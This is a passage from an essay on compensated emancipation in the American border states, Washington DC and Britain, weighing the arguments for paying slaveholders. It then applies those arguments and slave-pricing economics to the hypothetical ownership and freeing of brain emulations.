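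Delaware is the best test of how much opposition to Black equality mattered, because almost none of the other reasons applied there. Compensation would have cost a trivial sum, and few people owned slaves. Nearly 20,000 Black people in the state were already free, and 1,798 were slaves. Opponents of the compensated emancipation bill still argued that ending slavery would lead to Black people voting and claiming equality. Delaware's legislature later rejected the Thirteenth Amendment and did not ratify it until 1901.

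Compensation was also hard to pass because it would have gone only to slaveholders, who were a minority of voters. About 3 per cent of white families owned slaves in Delaware, 12 per cent in Maryland, 13 per cent in Missouri and 23 per cent in Kentucky. The other white families, whose votes decided the matter in each state, would have paid higher taxes for a buyout and lost whatever benefits they thought slavery gave them as white people. In Britain, the voters lived an ocean away from the people they were freeing, and the owners had very few allies left in the Commons and feared getting nothing.

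Some owners also cared about more than money. In November 1862 Lincoln offered George Robertson, a Kentucky judge, up to $500 of his own money for a slave who had run away to a Union regiment. Robertson declined, saying he wanted the courts to settle whether the army could override Kentucky law.

Some border-state politicians were open to the plan. Eight of the 28 members disagreed with the July letter, and most of them signed a shorter one promising to ask their people to consider it. That September, Senator John Henderson of Missouri told Lincoln that a very large meeting in one slaveholding county had backed compensated emancipation with only one vote against. Henderson was describing the success of his own speeches and may have exaggerated, but support for emancipation did grow in Missouri and Maryland as the war went on, and slavery became harder to maintain.

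### Payments in Washington and Maryland

Congress could abolish slavery in the District of Columbia without any state's consent because the Constitution put the District under its control. Lincoln would have preferred a gradual law approved by the District's voters, but the Act he signed on 16 April 1862 freed about 3,100 people at once, without a local vote. It set aside $1 million to compensate owners and $100,000 to help freed people who wanted to emigrate.

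Owners had ninety days to file a claim and had to swear loyalty to the Union. Three commissioners examined the claims and hired a slave dealer from Baltimore to help value the slaves. They could award no more than $300 a slave on average, and many owners received much less, according to Bunk, a website about American history. In July Congress passed a second law that let slaves petition for their own freedom papers if their owners had not filed a claim. The commissioners eventually approved payment for about 3,000 people.

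Goldin notes that $300 was a little under half the 1860 price of slaves in the area, and that owners readily sold at that price, probably because they were afraid of losing everything. But the Act freed the slaves whether or not anyone claimed compensation for them, so an owner could only choose between $300 and nothing. The Act shows that the federal government could run a compensation scheme quickly and honour it, though only for a very small number of people.

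The federal government mostly broke its promise to pay loyal Maryland slaveholders for enslaved men who enlisted in the Union army. Amanda Kleintop's *Compensated Emancipation in Maryland during the Civil War*, published in the Journal of the Civil War Era, sets out the evidence. In the summer of 1863, enslaved men were joining the army with or without their owners' consent. That October, the War Department issued General Orders 329, which promised loyal owners up to $300 for each man who enlisted, if the owner signed a deed freeing him. The order covered Maryland, two counties in Virginia and most of the other loyal slave states, but not Kentucky, where opposition to Black enlistment was fierce.

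An army officer on Maryland's Eastern Shore reported that loyal owners were "glad of a last chance to receive some compensation". Some neighbours wrote to the claims board, often anonymously, to accuse claimants of supporting secession. In February 1864 Maryland added its own payment of $100 to the owner and $100 to the soldier, and Congress wrote the federal promise into law. An owner could now hope for $400, the sum Lincoln had suggested two years earlier.

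The promise also helped to end slavery in the state. Marylanders were about to elect a convention to rewrite the state constitution, and one Unionist urged the board to settle some claims before the vote to help the antislavery candidates. In April and early May 1864 the War Department paid 14 owners, one of them a member of the board, a total of $6,900 for 25 claims. The board's clerk admitted to another owner that the board had passed some claims from each county partly because people were saying that the government did not mean to pay. The convention abolished slavery without compensation, and voters approved the new constitution that autumn by 375 votes.

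The War Department made no further payments that Kleintop could find. The board went on hearing claims until the department closed it in November 1865, and it awarded another $235,383 that nobody ever paid. Hearing claims from Maryland and the other border states cost $39,685 in salaries and office expenses, nearly six times what the owners received. Maryland kept its own promise more fully, paying $362,700 to 3,627 owners and, by 1869, $317,450 to 3,409 of the soldiers.

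The border-state congressmen had been right to doubt that Congress would pay, at least where payment depended on later votes, but they were wrong about the alternative to selling. Maryland's owners agreed to sell in 1863 because their slaves were already leaving, and by then the government no longer needed to pay owners for slavery to end.

### The Fourteenth Amendment

After the war, former owners still had a legal argument for payment. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and Gillman, Graber and Whittington report in *Emancipation and Property Rights in Slaves* that many Americans thought freeing slaves without payment broke this rule. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery but did not mention compensation.

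The Constitution had counted a slave as three-fifths of a person when it apportioned seats in the House, so with slavery gone the southern states would return to Congress with more seats than before. Republicans worried that southern members might join with northern Democrats to compensate the former owners, or to refuse to repay what the Union had borrowed to fight the war. During the debates some Republicans said they would pay for the slaves once somebody had brought the war dead back to life.

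Section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment dealt with both dangers. It guaranteed the Union's debt and barred the United States and every state from paying "any claim for the loss or emancipation of any slave". Congress had already suspended payments to the owners of enlisted men in 1867, but a later Congress could have resumed them by an ordinary vote. After the states ratified the amendment in July 1868, only another amendment could have revived the claims. The ban covered loyal owners as well as Confederates. Samuel Harrison, a Unionist slaveholder in Maryland who had claimed under General Orders 329, later wrote that the government had not kept faith with people like him.

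## Whether owners have a just claim to be paid

Harrison complained that the War Department had made a promise and then dropped it. The government had promised most slaveholders nothing, so they had to show that they deserved money or that paying them would do some good. In Parliament and Congress, their side relied on four arguments: that owners held slaves lawfully, that they had trusted the law, that the whole nation shared the guilt, and that payment would free people sooner. Abolitionists answered that nobody can own a person, and that if anyone was owed money, it was the slaves.

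### Lawful title

Henry Clay of Kentucky, himself a slaveholder, told the Senate in 1839, "that is property which the law declares to be property". Charles Buller, who wanted slavery to end and thought twenty million pounds far too much compensation, used the same argument in the Commons in 1833. He found property in slaves objectionable, but Hansard records him saying that it was "established by the laws of this country" and that Parliament had to respect it.

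Abolitionists attacked all three premises of the argument for paying owners: that the law made slaves property, that abolition takes that property, and that a government must pay for property it takes.

George Pryme accepted that British law had recognised property in the slaves whom planters imported, but denied that it had ever recognised property in their children. Planters cited a clause about children in the Act that set up the slave registers. Pryme replied that Parliament had included it to protect the children, by making it harder to pass off smuggled Africans as slaves born in the colony. Legal imports had stopped in 1808, so on his reading the owners had a title only to an ageing group of Africans. Charles Sumner, a senator from Massachusetts, made a similar point in an 1862 speech on slavery in Washington. Congress had adopted a Maryland law of 1715 that made slaves of "all negroes"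 and their children, and Sumner noted that it did not mention grandchildren.

Daniel O'Connell denied that owners had any title to their slaves. Kidnapping a man in Africa was a crime, he said, and keeping the man's son as a slave doubled it. Another member had compared a slave to a steam engine. O'Connell answered, according to Hansard, that an engine bought in England would still belong to its owner in Jamaica, but if an owner brought a slave from Jamaica to England, the Court of King's Bench would free the slave in half a minute. He was relying on the Somerset case of 1772, in which Lord Mansfield held that a master could not force a slave to leave England, though nobody thought the ruling applied in Jamaica.

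The first premise, that slaves were the planters' property, was true as a description of the law. Colonial statutes made the children of enslaved women slaves, and Parliament had let creditors seize slaves for debt since 1732. Viscount Sandon asked why anyone had proposed compensation if the planters had no property. The question was fair, because the government had based its offer on the price of slaves.

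The second premise is weaker. A writer in the Monthly Repository, a magazine with Unitarian roots, compared abolition with the compulsory purchase of land (July 1833, online at the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition). A nation that takes a field gets the use of it and pays for it, but a nation that frees a slave acquires nothing, because it is giving something back to the person it belonged to. An owner could reply that his loss is the same wherever the property goes. American courts have not always accepted that reply. In 1887 the Supreme Court refused to make Kansas pay a brewer whose brewery had lost most of its value when the state banned alcohol, reasoning that stopping a harmful use of property is different from taking it.

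Sumner attacked the third premise with the Fifth Amendment, which the owners relied on. It protects property, but it also forbids depriving any person of liberty without due process of law, and a slave was a person. An owner who invoked the amendment would be asking a court to enforce one part and ignore another. The argument from title therefore shows that owners had a legal right while slavery lasted, but not that they should be paid for losing it once the legislature has decided that nobody should have had it.

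### Trusting the law

Owners could also admit that slavery was wrong and still ask for money. History Workshop reports that they argued they had bought in good faith, in a legal trade, and that many had staked their fortunes on it. According to Hansard, a speaker in the Lords said on 30 May 1833 that the planters had held their slaves "under the sanction, the encouragement, and the authority of the Legislature". A few days later another peer listed the laws that had confirmed this kind of property, and the Earl of Ripon, in Hansard, summarized that peer's conclusion as a claim to full compensation.

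For this argument to work, the state must have encouraged people to invest, they must have had no good reason to expect the law to change, and the loss must be one that the public should bear. The first condition plainly held, but the second had become doubtful by 1833. Parliament had ended the slave trade in 1807 and in 1823 had called for reforms leading to emancipation, so anyone who bought a slave after 1823 knew the risk.

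Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist, examined the problem in general terms in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). Buyers who foresee a change in the law pay less. Suppose a slave is worth £100 if slavery is secure, and buyers see a 40 per cent chance that Parliament will abolish it next week without compensation. They will offer about £60. If abolition comes, the buyer loses £60, but he took that risk in return for a lower price. If Parliament pays him £100, he makes £40. And if everyone expects full payment from the start, the price stays at £100 and planters go on buying slaves and building sugar mills as though slavery would last for ever.

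Kaplow concluded that governments should usually let investors bear losses from new laws, as they bear losses from a fall in demand, and leave them to spread the risk by insuring or diversifying. The West Indian market fits his account fairly well, since fear of abolition had helped drive down estate prices before 1833. According to Hansard, Buxton told the Commons in July 1833 that men who had been bankrupt in April were now solvent, and called the compensation grant one of the luckiest windfalls the West India interest could have had.

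Not every owner had been speculating, though. Dorothy Little, a widow of seventy in Bristol, received £297 1s 6d for thirteen people in Jamaica. Someone in her position could hardly have insured against abolition, and may have had little else to live on. Frank Michelman, another American law professor, argued in 1967 that uncompensated losses also harm everyone else, who see that the state may ruin them next. But hardship is a reason to help people according to need, and a modest pension would have kept Little out of poverty. The government instead paid her about £23 for each person she owned, and because it paid other owners by the number of people they owned too, the most money went to those who were already rich.

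### Shared guilt

William Clay, the MP for Tower Hamlets, said that the planters had no claim on the slaves but had one on Britain, which had no right to "the luxury of doing good at the expense of others". Abraham Lincoln made a similar argument to Congress in December 1862. He wrote that southerners were no more responsible than northerners for bringing slavery to America, and that northerners had used slave-grown cotton and sugar and shared the profits. If the country was to give up this property for a common purpose, he asked, "is it not just that it be done at a common charge?"

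Sumner thought the case for payment was strongest in Washington, where Congress itself had made the laws. He said that no master there had taken a dollar of wages or sold a child without the help of Congress, and that he himself was glad to pay his share. In Britain, too, ministers could present the abolition loan as atonement for a "national sin", a phrase abolitionists had made familiar.

All this shows that the nation wronged the slaves, but under this argument the money goes to the owners. If two men rob a third and one of them has to give back the loot, he might ask the other to share the cost. An English court held in Merryweather v. Nixan (1799) that one wrongdoer could not claim a contribution from another. Modern English law allows such claims, but only after somebody has compensated the victim. The slaveholders had paid the slaves nothing, so there was no payment for the nation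 to share. Sumner, in *Ransom of Slaves at the National Capital*, hailed the Washington bill as "the first installment of that great debt" owed to an enslaved race. But the bill set aside a million dollars for the owners, while the freed people could get money only by leaving the country.

The argument also gives little guidance on how to divide the cost among taxpayers. A nation that pays because it profited ought to charge those who profited most, such as merchants, refiners and landowners with colonial estates. G. R. Robinson, the MP for Worcester, supported compensation but complained that a duty on sugar would fall mainly on working people who already paid too much tax. Rigby Wason moved that a tax on property in Britain should cover the whole expense, but the House rejected the motion without a vote.

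### Ransom

Sumner avoided most of these difficulties by calling the payment ransom rather than compensation, because a man who pays a kidnapper does not admit that the kidnapper owns the captive. Ralph Waldo Emerson had taken the same position in 1855, when he urged Americans to buy the slaves as Britain had done, "never conceding the right of the planter to own". William Lloyd Garrison, the best-known American opponent of compensation, defended the purchase of Frederick Douglass's freedom in 1846 on similar grounds. He wrote that the demand was unjust, but that he could submit to it to save a man if there was no other way.

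This argument assumes that paying will free people sooner or with less bloodshed, that their freedom is worth more than anything else the money could do, and that the payment will not lead to more captures. The first assumption was reasonable in Britain in 1833 and in Washington in 1862. It fails for France's payment to slaveholders in 1849, which cannot have been a ransom because France had freed the people the year before. Sumner saw this limit. In April 1864, when the Union was winning the war, he gave a speech on the Thirteenth Amendment that Project Gutenberg lists under the title "No Property in Man: Universal Emancipation without Compensation".

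Sumner tested the last assumption against an episode from the early republic. From 1785 Algerian corsairs seized American ships and enslaved their crews. Thomas Jefferson, as Secretary of State, wanted to buy the captives back as cheaply as possible, because a high price would send the corsairs looking for more Americans. He wrote in 1792 that, but for the danger to other sailors, the government would have freed the men long before at any price. The first American agents could offer no more than $200 a head. By 1794 the government was willing to pay up to $3,000, and it concluded a treaty the next year, by which time some captives had been held for about ten years. Jefferson's caution may have protected other sailors, but it prolonged the captivity of the men in Algiers.

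Sumner told the Senate to follow Jefferson and do nothing to "raise the market". An owner who is due a ransom has no claim to the market value of his slaves or any other particular sum. The right price is the lowest one he will accept. O'Connell had also compared compensation to ransoming captives from Algiers, but he argued for paying nothing, since Britain had eventually sent a fleet to bombard the city.

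### The case against paying

In December 1833, three months after the British Act became law, some sixty abolitionists met in Philadelphia and adopted the American Anti-Slavery Society's *Declaration of Sentiments*, which Garrison had drafted. It opposed paying the planters and gave five reasons:

- Payment would surrender the principle that "man cannot hold property in man".
- Slavery is a crime, so it is not something to be sold.
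- Freeing a slave takes nothing from the master, because it restores the slave to his rightful owner, himself.
- Immediate emancipation would destroy only "nominal" property, since free workers would be twice as valuable to the planters as slaves.
- Any compensation should go to the slaves and not to those who had "plundered and abused them".

The first reason is that paying owners can be taken as accepting that people are property. This concern had some basis in fact, since a Jamaican newspaper had already called it "a great point gained" that British ministers accepted that slaves were property. A legislature can limit the damage by calling the money a ransom, as Sumner did, but the British Act did not. Its commissioners sorted people into classes and multiplied the number in each by an average price, as a valuer would for a herd.

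The second and third reasons are the strongest, because they attack the owner's entitlement directly. If a man buys a stolen horse in good faith, the law of most countries makes him give it back without payment, and he has to seek his money back from the seller. The Declaration adds that if the slaves' families had been in bondage since the time of Pharaoh, their right to freedom would only have grown more solemn.

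The fourth reason differs from the others because it depends on what happens after emancipation. Sugar output rose in Antigua after emancipation and fell by half in Jamaica. Stanley had already answered a British version of this argument, that planters should be glad to lose their slaves because free labour was cheaper. He said it might be cheaper to hire horses than to keep them, but that did not entitle a friend to take his horses and charge him for the advice.

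The amount owed to the slaves can be roughly estimated. If an owner earned 10 per cent a year on the price of a slave, the return that Goldin uses, ten years of the slave's work repaid the whole price. The British owners got about 44 per cent of the average price in cash. Any owner who had held a working adult for more than four and a half years had therefore kept more of that person's earnings than the government paid him. An owner who had bought the slave the previous year had kept much less, and earlier owners owed most of the debt.

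Some freed people asked their former owners for back wages. In 1865 Jourdon Anderson, who had escaped from Tennessee to Ohio, received a letter from his former master asking him to come back to work. Anderson replied that he wanted his past wages first. He counted 32 years for himself at $25 a month and 20 years for his wife Mandy at $2 a week, a total of $11,680, and offered to deduct the cost of their clothes, three doctor's visits and the pulling of a tooth. Wages less upkeep is how an economist would define the surplus. The $11,680 was more than eight times the average price of two slaves in 1860, which was about $680 each. Emerson had also come to think that the money was owed to the slaves. In a poem he read in Boston on the day of the Emancipation Proclamation, he said that the ransom should be paid to the real owner, who was the slave.

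The British abolitionists had split over the grant six months before the Philadelphia meeting. Buxton said he voted for it cheerfully, because it would do the slaves good. O'Connell voted against it, believing that the planters had no claim, partly because abolition would make them safer. The 77 members on his side are a poor measure of abolitionist opinion, since some objected only to the expense and others, such as the Marquess of Chandos, belonged to the West India interest. Many abolitionists could accept the money but not the unpaid labour that came with it. In July Buxton said he was ready to pay the twenty million for complete emancipation, but that apprenticeship without wages was "a direct robbery of the negro". The writer in the Monthly Repository agreed that if the nation paid the owners, there was no excuse for taking the money again out of the freed people's labour.

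Most of the arguments on either side lead to a definite sum.

| Argument | What it would have a government pay | Payment after slavery has ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawful title | Full market value | Still due |
| Trusting the law | What the owner paid, less any discount for the risk of abolition | Still due |
| Shared guilt | Part of the owner's loss, once the slaves have been compensated | Still due |
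| Ransom | The least that owners will accept | Not due, unless promised beforehand |
| The slaves as creditors | Nothing to owners, and back wages to the slaves | Still due, to the slaves |

### The reparations comparison

On 9 February 2018 the British Treasury posted a "surprising" fact on Twitter, that "millions of you helped end the slave trade through your taxes", because the government had not finished repaying the abolition loan until 2015. The message confused the slave trade with slavery and did not say that the money had gone to slave owners. The Treasury deleted it after criticism from the historian David Olusoga and others. Many of these taxpayers were descended from people enslaved in the Caribbean, so the Treasury was in effect thanking them for helping to pay their ancestors' owners, however little of the old debt was left by 2015.

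The message gave campaigners for reparations a useful precedent. In 2014 Caricom, the organisation of Caribbean states, had adopted a ten-point plan asking European governments for a formal apology, debt cancellation and help with health and education. In the 1830s the British government decided tens of thousands of claims, many of them disputed, in under ten years, which counts against the common objection that nobody could work out who is owed what.

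In one respect, compensating living owners was easier than paying reparations would be today, because the owners could point to a loss of their own, while reparations would have to go to descendants. The philosopher Bernard Boxill argues that the slaves had a claim to the wages their masters withheld and that their heirs inherited that claim, like any other unpaid debt. The Slave Compensation Commission treated owners' claims the same way and passed a dead claimant's money to his heirs. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that old claims can weaken as circumstances change, because nobody can say how the victims and their children would have lived without the wrong, and because restoring old holdings can be unfair to people alive now.

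Waldron's doubts would matter much less for emulations. The freed workers would still exist, and the computers that ran them would probably have recorded every hour they worked. If a government freed them and then had to choose whom to pay first, it could estimate what it owed the workers much more accurately than any British official could in 1834.

### When the owner paid to make the worker

Most slaveholders had bought or inherited people whom someone else had captured or raised. A company that owned emulations might instead have paid for the scanning and years of development, and without that money the workers would not exist. It could argue that it had stolen nobody and had given life to people who were glad to have it.

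Planters made a similar claim about the children born on their estates. In 1832 John Innes told a parliamentary committee that it cost £226 14s 10d to rear a slave to the age of fourteen, five times the average price of a slave in Jamaica. Several planters had checked his figures at his request and found no mistakes. Buxton challenged the sum in the Commons. Other planters said that they made sixpence on each hundredweight of sugar, and a slave produced about ten hundredweight a year, so by the planters' own figures an owner spent £226 to earn five shillings a year. When planters added that only one child in three grew up to be an effective worker, Buxton tripled the cost to £680 4s 6d.

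Buxton meant to show that the planters' evidence was worthless, but one part of it was reasonable. Anyone who raises or develops something that may fail has to cover the failures as well as the successes. If a company spends £5 million on each of ten scans and only one works, the working emulation has cost £50 million. A fair rule for repaying makers would count the failed attempts and require somebody other than the makers to check the accounts. It should also leave out any work that owned emulations did without pay. Similarly, enslaved women did most of the work of rearing the children whose cost Innes was adding up.

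Paying to make an emulation does not make the maker its owner. Parents spend a great deal on their children and gain no right to what those children earn as adults. A fertility clinic may do more than anyone else to bring a particular child into existence, but it bills the parents. English courts have long been reluctant to charge people for benefits they never asked for. Lord Justice Bowen wrote in 1886 that "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs". An emulation did not ask anyone to scan a brain, so any claim the maker has to recover its costs is against those who wanted the emulation made, or against the public that now wants it freed.

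The argument that owners trusted the law is also weaker for future makers of emulations than it was for planters. Planters could say that slavery had seemed normal when their families went into it. Economists and philosophers have argued about the enslavement of emulations for years, though no one has made one yet, so a company that builds its business on owning them could hardly say that emancipation surprised it.

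Owning an emulation may be wrong even if making it was not. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski (2022) examines this question by looking at an emulation's dependence on whoever controls its computer. He starts from a definition under which one person is extremely vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs, only the other person can provide it, and that person is free to withhold it. An adult who boards a plane accepts this kind of dependence for a few hours, but an emulation cannot accept or refuse it beforehand and may remain dependent for its whole existence.

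Chomanski then imagines a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to have a frozen embryo grow into a child with a good prospect of a decent life. Balthasar would hold a device that could alter the child's personality or kill the child at any moment. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone always does what justice requires, but not in a world of cruel and selfish people. So whether it is right to make an emulation depends on what the law and other people will let its maker do to it. A company that made emulations where the law let it treat them as it liked would have a poor claim even to recover its costs. Its claim would be better if it had limited its own power from the start, for example by letting its emulations move to another company's computers.

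### The scanned person's consent

A company might also rely on a contract. The person who was scanned knew what the copies were for and signed an agreement that the copies would work for the company. Whether the copies are bound by it depends partly on whether they are the same person who signed.

Bostrom and Shulman hold that an emulation can be a way for the original person to survive, rather like waking from a coma. On that view, the original's promise binds the emulation just as a promise made yesterday binds someone today. The company still gets less than it wants, because most legal systems will not enforce a contract to be a slave. John Stuart Mill, who generally favoured letting adults make their own bargains, agreed that nobody should be "free not to be free". British and American courts don't usually force people to carry out even an ordinary employment contract, but make the person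 who breaks it pay damages.

Copying causes a further problem. Suppose an engineer agrees to work for five years after the scan. If the company starts a thousand copies and holds each to the promise, it gets five thousand years of work from a person who offered five. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities as a group, as the earlier and later stages of one person's life do. The thousand copies would then owe five years between them, or less than two days each.

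If a copy is a new person, she never signed anything, and under ordinary contract law two people cannot agree to put an obligation on a third. A mother cannot sign away her daughter's wages for life. The planters' title to children depended on denying this, and Pryme had singled out that part of their title. So the company does not own the copy in either case. It might have a claim for damages if she is the same person who signed, but it has no claim against her if she is a new person.

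The company could still ask the copy once she is awake. Bostrom and Shulman say that a digital mind capable of informed consent should not be put to work without it, but that consent is not always enough. The company could start a hundred copies in slightly different circumstances and keep only the one that said yes. It could also choose to scan people whose copies are likely to agree. Consent would count for little unless a copy who refused could keep running and find other work, and someone independent knew how many had refused.

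### Repaying costs and paying for future surplus

A maker's claim to its costs and its claim to future surplus can differ greatly in size. Suppose a company spent £50 million, including its failures, to get one good emulation of an engineer, and now runs a thousand copies, each bringing in a surplus of £20,000 a year after its running cost. Ignoring interest, the surplus repays the £50 million in two and a half years. But an owner who expects the same surplus to continue for ever, and discounts it at 10 per cent, will value each copy at £200,000 and the thousand at £200 million.

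| | On the day the copies start work | After two and a half years | After adding 9,000 more copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costs not yet recovered | £50 million | None | Only the cost of the new hardware |
| Value of future surplus | £200 million | £200 million | £2 billion, if wages hold |

The claim to costs shrinks to nothing as the copies work, but the claim to future surplus never shrinks by itself, and the company can multiply it by copying a file. It is also a claim to be paid for work that the emulations have not yet done and that the company would not have paid them for. If slaveholders had no right to the slaves' future labour, paying for the scanning does not give the company a right to the emulations' future labour either.

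Someone who bought the company after two and a half years, for £200 million, would call this unfair, because the first owners had recovered their costs and sold at a profit, and the loss would fall on the buyer. Many slaveholders were in the same position, having paid an earlier owner for a lifetime of labour. But the buyer's proper complaint is against the sellers, and a careful buyer would have asked them to cover the risk of emancipation or paid less because of it.

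A more practical reason to repay costs is that people might otherwise stop paying for scans. Parliament did not have to worry about this when it freed the slaves, because it did not want more people enslaved. A government might well want more emulations, as long as they were free. If a freed engineer could sell copies of everything she knew for little more than the cost of storage, the company that trained her could not earn back the £50 million it had spent, and other companies might not make the same investment. Bostrom and Shulman say that the economics of software may therefore require some limit on a copy's right to sell the valuable intellectual property it contains.

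A limit that stopped the engineer from selling her skills as a file, perhaps for a number of years, would be much narrower than ownership, because she could still choose her employer, keep her wages and stop work. A broader limit would be hard to justify. If she needed the company's permission to use her training, she would be back under its control, since her training is most of what she has to sell. A government could avoid the problem by repaying the company's unrecovered costs itself, or it could let makers take royalties on freed workers' earnings.

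Repaying costs already incurred encourages production only by changing what future makers expect. A government that promised in advance to repay audited costs, but not lost surplus, would give companies a reason to scan people without giving them a reason to own the copies.

That rule may not free anyone if the owners can resist. A company that expects £2 billion from its emulations won't willingly hand them over for the price of some hardware, and it might be able to hide them on another computer or move them to another country. The government might then have to consider paying a ransom, which would depend on what the company expected to earn by keeping them.

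## What an owned emulation would be worth

An emulation's owner collects its surplus every year. The least he would accept for giving it up is roughly the present value of its future surpluses, less a discount for the risk that the government frees it anyway. That sum could be several years of a country's output or almost nothing, depending mostly on who can make copies.

### The price of a worker who lasts

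Call the yearly wage w, the yearly running cost c and the interest rate r. An emulation does not age, so suppose that the surplus never stops. A surplus due in a year's time is worth (w − c)/(1 + r) today, because that sum would grow to w − c if the owner lent it out. The following year's surplus is worth (w − c)/(1 + r)², and so on. Adding them all up gives a short formula:

price = (w − c) ÷ r

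If the surplus is $90 a year and the interest rate is 10 per cent, the price is $900. Lending out $900 at 10 per cent also brings in $90 a year for ever, so nobody would pay more than $900 for the worker.

Slaves grew old and died, which ended the surplus. The price of a worker with n years left is given by the same formula, multiplied by 1 − 1/(1 + r)ⁿ. With thirty years left and interest at 10 per cent, that factor is 0.94, so a worker who lasts for ever is worth only 6 per cent more than one who will work for thirty years. At 5 per cent interest the difference is 30 per cent. An emulation's long life therefore affects its price less than its wage and running cost do.

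The formula fits what economic historians have found about American slaves. From the late 1950s, they estimated what a slave produced each year, subtracted the cost of food, upkeep and management, and compared the rest with what owners had paid. According to Econlib's encyclopedia entry on American slavery, the return averaged between 8 and 10 per cent, about the same as on other American investments. If buyers had usually paid much less than the present value of the surplus, the return would have been higher.

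Prices also rose and fell with the surplus. In the mid-1850s a prime field hand cost more than $1,200, which is consistent with a surplus of about $127 a year for thirty years, discounted at 10 per cent. A skilled blacksmith cost 55 per cent more, and a disabled or unreliable slave up to 65 per cent less. Prices generally peaked when slaves were in their mid-to-late twenties, at full strength and with most of their working lives ahead of them.

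### When owning a worker pays

If the wage is no higher than the cost of subsistence, the formula gives a price of zero. Domar's *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) uses this to explain why some societies enslave their workers and others do not. He had presented the argument in a 1969 working paper, *The Causes of Slavery*, which starts with Russia.

In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, Moscow fought long wars and could not support its soldiers out of taxes, so it gave them land. The soldiers needed peasants to work it, but Russia's conquests kept opening new land where peasants could settle. Landowners therefore had to compete for labour, and the peasants kept nearly everything they produced. Under pressure from the soldiers, the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move, and by the middle of the seventeenth century they were serfs. Their masters no longer had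 to compete for them and could take whatever they produced above subsistence. Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but not all three.

He also described how slavery could end by itself. If the population grows and technology doesn't improve, each extra worker adds less output, until the last one hired produces only enough to live on. A free man then costs little more to employ than a slave and is probably less trouble. Owning people becomes pointless, and the income goes to landowners.

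The economist Paul Krugman retold the story in an essay that Rosa (2009), in *The Causes of Serfdom (and Slavery)*, dates to 2003, and that Hanson quotes in part in Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*. In Krugman's version, gunpowder made the steppe nomads much less dangerous, which let Russians settle the rich lands of the Ukraine. Labour became scarce, so free workers could have demanded high wages, and the ruling class tied them down to prevent this. Western Europe was so crowded by 1300 that serfdom there had already "withered away from lack of interest".

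The Black Death left western Europe with plentiful land and scarce workers after 1348. This should have brought serfdom back, but landlords failed to restore it, and the blog Observational Epidemiology (2011) quotes Krugman asking why. Domar thought English landlords had disagreed among themselves, since those who had lost the most tenants wanted peasants to be free to move to them. He also wondered whether landlords had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but English wool exports fell by 27 per cent between 1350 and 1400. Neither Krugman nor Domar claimed to have solved the puzzle, and Rosa thinks the ratio of land to labour explains only a small part of serfdom.

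Later studies support Domar on the motive. *Was Domar Right?*, by Klein and Ogilvie, examines 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757 and finds that lords used more coercion where there was more land per worker. *Contagious Coercion* (2023) uses thousands of Estonian serf contracts from around the time of a plague and finds that lords demanded more work when labour was scarce, especially where peasants had no other options and lords faced little competition for them. Advantage (2018), a University of Warwick magazine, describes a theory by Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky that accounts for both results. Scarcity makes a worker more valuable to his master, but it also gives him better places to run to, which can make coercion fail.

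An owned emulation would have almost nowhere to run to, so it would be closer to the Estonian serfs than to the English peasants of 1350. Its owner's gain would therefore depend mainly on the gap between the wage and the running cost.

### Why copying pushes wages down

Wages should fall a long way if anyone can copy a good worker. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) gives the example of an emulated contract lawyer who gets an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy of her, and who does not mind whether there are more people like her. She will probably agree if the copy can earn enough to make its life worth living, and she may agree even if the copy has to start by repaying a loan for its own computer. Because each copy adds another lawyer to the market, even a few emulations who think this way would push lawyers' wages down to about the lowest that any of them would accept. A large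 share of all lawyers would then be copies of the emulation who accepted that wage.

An owner can copy his emulation without its consent, and he gains from each new copy that will earn more than it costs to run. As competing owners make more copies, the wage falls until almost no surplus is left. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says the wage would still have to cover the cost of renting and running the computer, the cost of training divided by the number of copies, and whatever it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job.

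Talent would not protect a worker's wage either, because a brilliant emulation is as easy to copy as a dull one. *The Age of Em*, in a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, predicts that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors because lawyers would no longer be expensive. The passage assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing. If owners control the copying, the emulations' willingness hardly matters, and the second assumption becomes that the owners compete with each other.

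In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* Hanson imagines emulations that cost $10 a year each while the market wage is $100. The table applies the price formula to a billion copies, using his figures and lower wages. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows what an emulation would cost or earn.

| Wage | Running cost | Interest rate | Price per copy | A billion copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | $10 | 10% | $900 | $900 billion |
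| $11 | $10 | 10% | $10 | $10 billion |
| $10.10 | $10 | 10% | $1 | $1 billion |
| $100 | $10 | 100% | $90 | $90 billion |

A fall in the wage from $100 to $10.10, about 90 per cent, cuts the owners' wealth by 99.9 per cent. Competition could well push the wage that low. If it costs $1 billion to train an engineer and owners then run a billion copies of her, each copy has to earn back one dollar, which at 10 per cent interest is ten cents a year. The copies are then worth $1 billion together, which is what the training cost. So under such competition, paying owners the market value of their emulations would be about the same as repaying their costs, though the two sums differed widely in the case of the £50 million engineer.

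The word "subsistence" covers a wide range of wages. The blog Bayesian Investor, reviewing *The Age of Em* in 2016, asked whether Hanson meant wages 50 per cent above subsistence or 1 per cent. An unsigned reply, apparently from Hanson, guesses that 10 per cent would be typical, which is the $11 row of the table. At 50 per cent, the billion copies would be worth $50 billion.

The last row shows the effect of a high interest rate. Hanson expects the economy of emulations to double every month, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. Such an economy would be 4,096 times as large after a year, and investors in it would not lend at 10 per cent. At 100 per cent a year, which is low compared with that growth, half of an emulation's price comes from the first year's surplus.

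### What could keep the surplus large

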